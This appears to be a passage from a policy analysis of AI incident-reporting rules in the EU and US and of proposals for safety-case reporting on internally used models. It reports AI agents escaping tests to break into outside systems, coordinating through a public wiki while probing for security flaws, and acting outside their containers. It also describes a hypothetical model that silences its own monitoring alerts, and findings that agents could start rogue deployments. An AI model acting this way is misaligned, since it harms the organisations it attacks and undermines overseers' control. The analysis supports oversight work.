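| Renewed Model Report | December 4, or six months after any later update | Six months after June 4, unless exempt |
| Review of the framework | March 1, 2028, or sooner | 12 months after release, unless the break-in requires one earlier |

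The AI Office learns of the break-in 12 days after it happens, and seven of those days pass before anyone detects it. If the Code required only the model report renewal, the office might not have learned of the break-in until December 4, 178 days after it happened.

The weakest deadline is for the Model Report update after the break-in. The update would explain whether the company still considers the model safe to sell, and why. Until the update arrives, the AI Office has incident reports describing what went wrong and a Model Report from before the break-in. A 30-day limit, with a short interim version, would make it much harder for a company to delay the update.

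### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own test. If the attack counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report was due on July 25. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on July 23 that OpenAI had sent a notification. OpenAI therefore seems to have met the deadline.

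Notification may have been even faster. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before their incidents became public. That means no later than July 21 for OpenAI and no later than July 30 for Anthropic, which doesn't show whether Anthropic met the July 29 deadline.

So the European authorities received a notice about an attack that California officials considered below their own state's threshold. It is less clear whether the Act required that notice. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act's wording gives some support to both claims.

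The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted by Kodama and Chen, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Swissinfo reports that two models carried out the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model that OpenAI had not yet released. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, the exclusion did not apply to it, and its involvement could have been enough to make the attack reportable. If the unreleased model alone had escaped, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not cover it yet. The overseer's right to be told about an attack would then depend on which models the company was testing.

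### Whether the Act covers tests before release

The Commission rejects that reading. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Regnier argues that the Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the Act, say the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Experts cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* also think the Act probably does not cover the 2026 test incidents.

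The Commission has a reasonable argument based on the Act's structure. A company may have to notify it about a model before training is finished, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply to any unreleased model. The Code's incident commitment also covers a model's entire lifecycle, including development before release.

Its critics can reply that the notice concerns a model the company intends to sell, and that a voluntary code can't extend the law. The definition of a general-purpose model also has no exception for tests that go wrong and affect the market.

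Hardwareluxx mentions another possible route, which is that the Act's exemption for research and testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A regulator could argue that a test became a real-world test when the agents reached the internet, but a company would answer that it had designed the test to stay in a closed environment.

The critics seem to have the better reading of the definition, at least for incidents that involve only unreleased models. Legislators could settle this by stating that the duty to report incidents begins with training. Otherwise, companies can argue that they don't have to report such incidents.

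### How serious an incident has to be

*AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident lists four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach is not on the list. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting one, but a company could still argue that a break-in with little damage is not a serious incident under the Act.

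Official guidance does little to clarify which incidents general-purpose model providers must report. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk systems and expressly leaves out the duty of general-purpose model providers. The Commission published a reporting template for those providers in November 2025, according to MLex (2025), but a template that shows a company what to write doesn't necessarily settle which incidents require a report.

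In another OpenAI incident, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a message board between May 11 and July 2, 2026. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) cites four independent researchers who counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. Some of the agents also tried to get around their restrictions and exploit the site's security flaws.

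Hennis concludes, probably correctly, that this fell below the Act's threshold, because nobody was hurt and posts on a dormant wiki are hard to describe as serious harm to property. But thousands of agents had found a way to coordinate outside OpenAI's systems, and some were looking for security flaws, weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face. A duty to report near misses would have covered the activity on the wiki, but OpenAI might still not have reported it before the attack, because it is unclear when the company discovered what the agents were doing.

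### What the Commission can enforce

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now investigate companies, order them to correct problems and fine them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission can also request information, get access to models and order recalls. WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that it can interview staff and cut a company off from the European market.

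The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds every company with a covered model on the European market. Meta must therefore report serious incidents without undue delay, although it has not accepted the Code's limits of 2 to 15 days. It must also show the Commission that it has other adequate means of meeting its obligations.

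In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing a company's measures with those in the Code. A company that refuses to sign the Code has more freedom over timing, but the Commission warns in the same guidelines that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, even for signatories. If a signatory reported a breach on the ninth day, the Commission would presumably have to show that this was an undue delay under the Act, though the company's acceptance of a five-day limit would be strong evidence that it was.

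### Evidence on compliance so far

OpenAI's prompt notice about Hugging Face is the best evidence that the deadlines can work, but its record on other incidents is less clear. On September 18, 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had filed no formal report about an incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers say OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that the company could not confirm the attempted exploit.

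Euractiv also reports that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. This conflicts with ABC Color's September 7 account, in which Regnier was asked about the wiki and confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when. He may have meant the earlier report about Hugging Face, which would reconcile the two accounts, but neither article makes clear whether he did.

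Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly, because the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI did report, seems to be the most serious of its known incidents. But the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be, so the missing reports do not prove that OpenAI broke the law.

By early September, the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, on subjects ranging from copyright to safety. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. The Commission's published description of its first requests covers security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

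The AI Office can demand more information when a company's account lacks detail, which is an advantage over a system that only receives reports. But the office has only about 125 staff for all its work under the Act, including 38 posts announced in July, and Benifei considers this far too few. Access to models can also be slow. It took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos, following US export control orders.

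As of mid-October, the Commission had not announced any violation by OpenAI or Anthropic, or any fine, over these incidents. It had also not said publicly whether its letters to the two companies were simple requests or formal decisions.

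## The United States government: from proposed quarterly filings to immediate disclosure

The US federal government has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but it has twice tried to get safety information from frontier developers. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers report every quarter, whether or not anything had gone wrong, but the proposal never took effect. In October 2026 a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, though this instruction does not appear to be based on any law.

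### The 2024 proposal

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful AI models. The department sent these companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. In the Federal Register (2024) of September 11, it proposed making the reports a standing duty. A company would have had to file if it was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

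- training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California later used
- acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second and very fast connections between its machines.

A cluster at the second threshold could complete a training run at the first in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. At 40 percent of its maximum speed, it would need about 29 days. A company could therefore start and finish a run between two quarterly filings, which is a good reason to ask about plans as well as current work.

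The first filing would have been a short email. The department would then have sent detailed questions.

| Step | Company's deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice of current and planned activities | January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 |
| Answers to the department's questions | 30 days after receiving them |
| Correction of an incomplete filing | 14 days after the department points it out |
| Answers to requests for clarification | 7 days, unless the department grants an extension |
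| Statement that the company has no such activities | Each of the seven quarterly dates after its last notice |

The proposal gave the department no deadline for sending its questions. If the department took a week to write them and another week to read the answers, a company that filed on April 15 would answer on May 22 and clarify its answers on June 5. The government would have known about a planned training run early, but would have waited about seven weeks for the full details.

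The questions would have covered security during training, who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws). The department particularly wanted results on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing events, and self-replication. It could also ask for other information about safety or national security. The proposal did not require any particular test, only that companies report the red-teaming they had done, so a company that tested less would have had less to report.

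### Its cost and its weak points

The department estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If all 15 had filed, each would have spent about 83 hours per quarter, roughly two weeks' work for one person. If only five had filed, each would have spent 250 hours per quarter. Either is little work for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. But the department made this estimate before anyone had filed a quarterly report, and it didn't show how it arrived at the number.

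The department asked for comments on how often companies should file, how it should store their answers, and where to set the thresholds. Storage was probably the hardest problem, because the answers would have described in one place how every leading American developer protects its models, which would be very useful to anyone trying to steal them. The department acknowledged that the training threshold was above the level of all or virtually all models then in use, so at first companies would have reported mostly on models they were still planning or building.

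The legal basis was also debatable. The department relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. It reasoned that the armed forces would use products built on these models, so the government needed to know whether the models were safe and reliable. That argument is fairly strong for a model that can carry out cyberattacks, but it would be weak for a chatbot that flatters its users.

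The law firm Hinckley Allen wrote in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* that companies that ignored the rule would risk civil and criminal penalties, and it expected a final rule within months. The department had not issued one when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the quarterly filings never began.

### The October 2026 demand

Trump's administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Days later, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had filed visa applications, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents and move quickly to remedy any harm, according to Hoefer. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence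 Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The task force described disclosure as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report, found no explanation of how the government would check compliance or punish violations. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton was still discussing mandatory reporting on October 17 as something the task force was considering, which would be odd if companies already had a legal duty to report.

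The White House accord that six companies signed on September 29 doesn't supply one either. It calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on models. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that the accord appears to have no legal force, and that nothing released by early October gave the task force a role in enforcing it.

Companies still have reasons to take the demand seriously. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says this group will also be the department's main contact for the Super Intelligence Force. Prosecutors might be able to use existing law against a company whose agent broke into someone's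 computer, but the penalty would be for the break-in, not the late notice.

### Who should receive a notice, and about what

The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on October 15. It assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, to build a system through which developers would warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that attendees did not discuss new laws or rules.

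The next day, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a separate set of voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. The incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

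This definition solves a problem with California's law, under which most of the 2026 agent incidents did not count because nobody was hurt. But it does not match the list for Michael's system. The next table applies both to hypothetical events.

| Event | Control incident under the federal practices? | On the list for Michael's system? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test and submits a real government form | Yes | Probably, as an "other" problem |
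| An agent switches off a monitor inside the company | Yes, if significant | Unclear |
| An agent tries to leave its test, and a filter stops it | Probably a near miss | Unclear |
| A user jailbreaks a public chatbot | No | Yes |
| A hidden instruction on a web page makes an agent attack a server | No | Yes, as a hack |
| A thief copies a model's weights | No | Yes, as a breach |

The fifth event falls outside the agencies' definition because they treat an action directed by an attacker as instructed. This makes sense for research into why agents misbehave, but the server's owner would need a warning either way. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga criticizes this exclusion and the general lack of attention to victims.

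The recipients differ too. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask companies to share information about control incidents and near misses with specialist centers at NIST and the NSA, and to meet any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA. They also want companies to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. A company whose agent broke into a federal website might have to contact the affected agency, NIST, the NSA, CISA and Michael's office. Australia's experience with the Medicare break-in suggests that officials may not forward a notice quickly, so a single address that sent each notice to every relevant office would help.

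The best-known legal duty to report to CISA isn't in force yet. A 2022 law will require critical infrastructure organizations to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one occurred. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the final rule had been awaiting White House review since October 1 and was still pending on November 11. Commenters on the draft had asked for clearer definitions and less paperwork. It is unknown whether the rule will cover AI developers.

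### A quarter in which nothing goes wrong

Suppose a company trains a large model from April to June and has no incidents. Under the 2024 proposal, the government would have learned of the training run by April 15. By early June it would have had the company's red-team results and a description of its security. On July 15 it would have received the company's plans for the next six months. Officials would have known whom to contact if a filing had not arrived.

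Under the 2026 demand, the government would receive nothing and would not know the model existed unless the company chose to disclose it. The company's silence could also mean that it was withholding information about an incident.

The 2024 filings would not have ruled that out either. A company with nothing to file would have confirmed that it was not training a large model or acquiring a large cluster, but not that its existing models had caused no incidents. The department had left itself room to ask about other safety matters, so it could have added a question about incidents, but the proposal did not require one.

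The accord might produce some regular information inside the companies. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31 to monitor model safety. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. An auditor could find problems a company had missed, but these milestones don't include sending the auditor's findings to the government.

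### A quarter with a failure the developer has not noticed

Neither design would reveal a failure that the developer doesn't know about. A quarterly filing might even be falsely reassuring. When Anthropic's agents broke into three organizations, the company believed that its tests had no internet access. If the Commerce Department had asked how Anthropic contained its tests, an honest answer would have included that mistaken belief.

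The filing could still have prompted officials to ask more questions. If red-team results had shown that the model was good at breaking into computers, a cautious official could have asked how the company knew that its tests were isolated. This would have been better than receiving nothing, but only if officials had the time and expertise to follow up.

Immediate disclosure is faster than quarterly filing once the developer finds the failure. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in by August 12, 2026, and if it had disclosed it immediately, the US government would have known by that date. Under the 2024 schedule, if the department had taken a week to write its questions after the July 15 notice, OpenAI's answers would have been due on August 21. They could have included the break-in only if the department had asked about incidents. Otherwise, the next set of answers would have come in November.

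The voluntary practices address detection more than either reporting design does. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to create channels through which affected outsiders can report incidents. They also suggest testing whether monitors work and placing canaries, markers that reveal when an agent has gone outside its permitted area. The Mitiga executive points out that the recommended monitoring omits records of logins and access credentials, which an agent doesn't write itself.

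### How "immediately" can produce too many notices and too few

The task force's demand does not define which events require a notice or when the time limit for sending one begins. "Immediately" could mean within minutes of an automated alert, or after the company's lawyers decide that an incident occurred.

A company may report every alert because it fears the task force. Jailbreaks alone could produce a large number of notices, because people constantly try to jailbreak public chatbots and often succeed. Suppose 500 notices arrive at once, one of them describes a serious break-in, and officials can assess 20 a day in random order. They would need 25 working days to assess them all, and the serious notice would wait about 13 working days on average. That is more than two weeks, so officials would learn of the break-in later than if they received only a few notices and the company took the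 full 15 days that California allows.

Another company may be more afraid of prosecutors. Its lawyers can decide that an agent's action wasn't significant, or that the investigation isn't finished, and the task force has no definition it can use to contradict them. The Justice Department's role makes this more likely. The same company might do both, reporting harmless events at once while its lawyers spend weeks on a serious one.

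The number of notices would then depend more on each company's lawyers than on its models. The Mitiga executive's figures give some idea of how much the definition could matter. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorized actions by agents between July and October 2026, but his own tally from lab reports and other documented cases is probably over 80. He doesn't explain how he separated one case from another, and his company sells security services, so the higher number is only a rough indication.

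The federal definition of a control incident would be a better reporting trigger than none, but "significant" is still vague. NIST, NSA and CISA leave a common severity scale to future work and advise each company to set its own criteria in the meantime. Six companies could therefore each use different criteria for what to report. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans to examine what AI incident reports should contain and how organizations should share them.

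Michael could fix much of this without waiting for a complete severity scale. His system could call for a short notice within 72 hours of when a company reasonably believes that its agent has entered an outsider's system without permission. The clock would start at the same point as under the cyber incident law, and most of the argument about severity would go away. Without legislation or a formal rule, the notice would still be voluntary, but companies would at least know what the government was asking for. The task force's 120 days run out around February 12, 2027, and the milestones announced on December 3 include none for incident reporting.

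## Proposals to report when the safety case changes

The White House task force demanded immediate disclosure but left each company to decide which events to report. Two research papers from 2026 propose a more definite rule for models that a developer uses internally. The developer would report again whenever a change undermined its safety case (its argument that the model is acceptably safe), and would report quarterly in any case.

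### Why internal use has no natural reporting date

A public release happens on a known day, and developers usually publish a system card with it describing the model's tests and risks. Inside the company, a model can change every week as engineers train it further, connect it to new tools, give it more permissions, or swap it for a variant. Charnock and colleagues conclude that internal use probably has no distinct moments when it would be natural to report.

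Anthropic's recent models show how quickly a developer can produce new versions. The blogger thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the released Mythos 5.2 is a variant of an internal model called Model 3. METR had tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the released one, and Anthropic also had a Model 4. A report on the released model alone would have left out both the early version and Model 4.

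Some internal models never reach the public. Anthropic said in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that it trains many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, including Model 2. Employees were still using Model 2 heavily to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Companies may also use a model internally long before they release it. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI did this with GPT-4 for about six months.

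System cards also tend to cover only the work that went into the released model. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report partly because other internal uses, such as running evaluations, could otherwise go unreported.

Lawmakers could set a reporting date instead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that at the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments before a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. These assessments would cover a new model from its first day, but not a tool that someone connects to it two months later.

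### Three questions for the developer

Delaney and colleagues set out a decision tree that a developer would follow to work out whether it owes the regulator a report.

A system counts as riskier than any the developer has released if it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. Examples include a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual safety filters, and a model that reasons in strings of numbers instead of words people can read. If the system is no riskier than the developer's public ones, the developer has only its existing legal duties.

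The reasoning is that the public is already exposed to the risks of released models, so a safety case only has to address the additional risk from internal use. But the test can miss the risk added by giving a model more access. Suppose employees let a publicly available model edit the company's training code. The model would meet none of the three listed conditions, because it has the same capabilities and safeguards as the public version, but it could do damage that no customer's copy could. Delaney and colleagues include expanded access in their definition of internal use, so they probably want such cases covered, but a developer could read the list narrowly.

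Charnock and colleagues' proposal avoids this problem by covering any model that works on "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not the public can also use it.

Under the proposal, a developer has 14 days to send an update when something has invalidated its previous safety case. This condition is met if the developer has no safety case yet, if the model's means, motive or opportunity to cause harm has increased since the last report, or if there has been a significant and unforeseen incident. A serious change requires a comprehensive update, while a partial change requires an update on only the factors affected. The fixed limit is an improvement on the EU's "reasonable" time, but the proposal doesn't specify whether the 14 days start when the change happens or when the developer notices it.

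The developer sends a quarterly report even if its safety case still holds, and the report can be much like the previous one.

### Means, motive and opportunity

The three risk factors come from work by METR. Delaney and colleagues apply them both to models that misbehave on their own and to employees who misuse a model.

| Factor | What it means for a model | A change that could require a report |
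|---|---|---|
| Means | It is able to cause serious harm and hide it | Its scores on hacking or AI research tests jump |
| Motive | It is inclined to cause harm | It acts against the developer in a test where it appears to be unmonitored |
| Opportunity | The company's controls would let it cause harm undetected | It gets new permissions, or a test shows that monitors miss what it does |

An employee's means depend on how much more help the internal model gives than public models do. Their motive depends on security vetting and past violations, and their opportunity depends on access and monitoring.

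A safety case that relies on the model lacking the means to cause harm becomes weaker as models improve. One that relies on the model lacking the opportunity needs regular attempts to break the controls. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Under the decision tree, a finding like this could require an update even if the model had not changed.

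Motive will probably become the most important factor, since very capable models with wide access will have both the means and the opportunity. It is also the hardest to measure, because models sometimes fake good behavior, so a developer could miss a change in it. Delaney and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to report any concerning behavior seen in internal use, even if it did no serious harm. In September 2026, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not said how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorized container, a number that a routine report could include.

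The length of a report would depend on how much had changed. A large jump in capability would call for red-teaming, tests of the company's controls, and studies of how much the model helps people do dangerous things. A quarterly report on a stable system could reaffirm the old safety case and update a few figures, such as the number of people with access and the number of security incidents. Developers could cite recent evaluations instead of repeating expensive ones, but if they left out a type of evidence, they would have to explain why.

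### The case for a schedule, and for a trigger

Charnock and colleagues propose reporting both every 90 days, which is easier to enforce, and after significant changes, which can be more informative for overseers. They leave the definition of a significant change to future work, but suggest that one possibility is a change that invalidates a safety case. They would also have developers report new uses on privileged tasks, even if the developers think the existing safety case covers them.

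A trigger relies on the company to decide whether a new permission or a bad test result matters. Charnock and colleagues also worry that frequent changes would encourage companies to rush their reports or prepare them improperly. But fixed schedules can also encourage rushing. Anthropic's original policy required evaluations every three months, and Anthropic (2026) says it finished one round three days late because the extra time allowed better testing. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushing.

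This evidence is useful, but it concerns full evaluations and comes from a company with an interest in fewer deadlines. A quarterly report that reuses recent results should take much less time, though nobody has measured how much less. Charnock and colleagues did not measure costs either, but they expect that developers will first have to build an inventory of their internal models.

### Six months under three rules

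Suppose a developer sends a report on December 31. On January 20 it starts using a new, more capable model internally. Over the next few months it gives the model five small tools:

- searching the company's code (February 10)
- editing that code (February 28)
- running jobs on the computing cluster (March 20)
- reading alerts from the monitoring system (April 8)
- merging minor code changes without human review (April 26)

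On June 9, an engineer discovers that the model has just edited the monitoring code to silence an alert that kept interrupting its work.

The next table shows when the regulator would learn of each event, assuming reports arrive on the day they are due, the developer considers each tool too minor to report by itself, and each report under the combined rule restarts the 90-day clock.

| Event | Quarterly reports only | Reports after changes only | Both |
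|---|---|---|---|
| New model (January 20) | March 31 | February 3 | February 3 |
| First three tools | March 31 | June 23 | May 4 |
| Last two tools | June 30 | June 23 | May 4 |
| Incident (June 9) | June 30 | June 23 | June 23 |
| Total reports | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Combining the rules requires one more report than either rule alone, but the regulator learns about the model within two weeks and sees all five tools listed together 36 days before the incident. It could then ask why a model that reads monitoring alerts is also allowed to change code without review. If reports were due only after changes, the regulator would learn about the tools only because something had gone wrong.

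If the developer also had to report at the end of every calendar quarter, regardless of any other reports it had sent, it would send four reports, two of them a week apart. Setting each deadline by the date of the last report avoids that.

The five tools show how small changes can add up. Suppose the developer could measure risk as a single number and had to report an increase of 25 percent. If each tool raised the risk by 10 percent, no single tool would require a report, but together they would raise the risk by 61 percent (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61).

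Comparing the risk with its level at the last report would solve part of the problem. The third tool would bring the increase to 33 percent, so the developer would have to send an update by April 3. Delaney and colleagues refer to increases since the previous report, but also say that a minor change, such as one new tool, doesn't by itself bring a system into scope, so somebody at the company would have to keep a running total of the increases.

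Quarterly reports could still hide a steady rise in risk if each one became the baseline for the next. Risk could rise by 24 percent every quarter without reaching the trigger, and after a year it would be about 2.4 times as high (1.24^4 ≈ 2.36). The developer should therefore also compare the current system with the one covered by its last full safety case.

Real risk is harder to add up, because tools can be more dangerous together than apart. A developer that assesses five tools separately examines none of the ten possible pairs. In the example, reading alerts and editing code were each fairly harmless until the model could do both.

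### Anthropic's schedule and triggers

Anthropic already combines a schedule with triggers, although both are looser than the researchers propose. Version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, took effect in February 2026 and commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and its riskier internal ones as of a date no more than 30 days before publication.

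Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analyzed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

| | Delaney and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time between scheduled reports | 3 months | 6 months |
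| Deadline after a change in an internal model | 14 days | 30 days |
| When the deadline starts | Not specified | When Anthropic determines that the risk is significantly greater |
| Does an incident require an update? | Yes, if significant and unforeseen | No separate trigger |

Both of Anthropic's reporting triggers concern new models, so neither applies when a safeguard fails or an existing model misbehaves. Under its policy, Anthropic will generally report changes in its safeguards in the next Risk Report.

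The first Risk Report, published in February 2026, was soon out of date. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that its claims cover Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not Mythos Preview, which Anthropic began using internally on February 24. Anthropic published a separate risk report on Mythos Preview in April, at least 36 days after that use began. A 14-day limit would have required a report by March 10. The April report has a section on observations that could change Anthropic's assessment, which readers can check against later events.

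The next full report came out on August 14 and described the situation as of July 15. It raised the estimated risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and Axios reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. The company found those incidents on July 24, after the coverage date. Its policy allows a report to include later information but doesn't guarantee that it will be complete.

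The timing was lucky, because if the report had come out in early July, the next one might not have been due until January. Anthropic would probably have announced the new rating sooner in a system card, as it did again in September's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but that would have depended on when it released a model.

The August report also disclosed a much older problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap in the filters lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, so the February report came out while the filters were still off. If Anthropic discovered the gap by the end of April, a 14-day rule would have required a notice by May 14, three months before the public learned of it. The gap would be a clear change in opportunity, since the company's safety case would have depended on a safeguard that was not working.

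A report can also be on time but unconvincing. METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report both covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure, asks for it.

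Because Anthropic's policy is voluntary, missing one of its deadlines may have no legal consequences. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but Anthropic has a separate framework for legal compliance. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says this framework has no binding provisions on internal use, in a list that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If he is right, Anthropic may have publicly promised to follow the triggers for internal models without being legally required to.

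### METR's review of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. METR had access to the companies' internal models and to private information about how employees used them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. The companies could no longer rely comfortably on a lack of means or motive, so their safety arguments had to rest more on their controls. Under the rule that Delaney and colleagues propose, a company whose safety case had assumed that its agents lacked the ability or the motive would have had to provide an update.

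This may be consistent with Anthropic's own ratings, because a small group of agents could run without permission and still be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its June system card for Mythos 5 rated alignment risk "very low", although the card's summary said "low" until Anthropic (2026) corrected the mistake on June 25.

A review like METR's doesn't depend on a developer deciding that something significant has happened. Using the same dates for all four companies also makes them easier to compare. But the review was a pilot that needed the companies' cooperation. It ended about two months before OpenAI detected irregular activity in May and four months before the attack on Hugging Face, so it could not replace notices of later changes. An overseer could still use it as an independent starting point for judging whether a developer's next update left something out.

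### Triggers based on computing power

Developers and researchers have also proposed triggers that need less judgment. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that technical teams in a hypothetical AI project run by the US government report to the project's leaders every quarter, whenever "effective compute" grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous capabilities.

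Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method achieves the same result with half the computation, it doubles the effective compute of a training run of the same size. Hastings-Woodhouse lists earlier company policies that required new evaluations after effective compute grew by a factor of two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind.

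These triggers produce reports more often when progress is faster. If effective compute grows steadily by a factor of g each year, it takes 12 × ln(k) / ln(g) months to grow by a factor of k. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year.

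| Trigger | Effective compute grows 9 times a year | Effective compute grows 81 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 4 times | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

Faster progress would therefore bring more frequent reports without anyone having to change the rule. In practice the intervals would be less regular, because effective compute jumps when a company trains a new model.

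These triggers are poor at detecting changes made after the main training run. Further training that adds 2 percent to a model's compute barely counts towards a doubling, even if it makes the model much better at working as an agent. Removing a safety filter or giving a model the right to merge code takes almost no compute. The five tools in the six-month example would leave effective compute unchanged. Effective compute is at best an indicator of means, and gives little information about motive or opportunity.

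From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment after effective compute had grown fourfold or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. The six-month trigger covered changes that the compute trigger missed. Version 3 of the policy has no compute trigger for Risk Reports and relies on the company to judge whether a model's capabilities or risks are significantly greater.

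A compute trigger could still help an overseer check that judgment. If a developer has quadrupled its effective compute since its last safety case but reported no significant change in risk, the overseer has a specific reason to ask for the test results.

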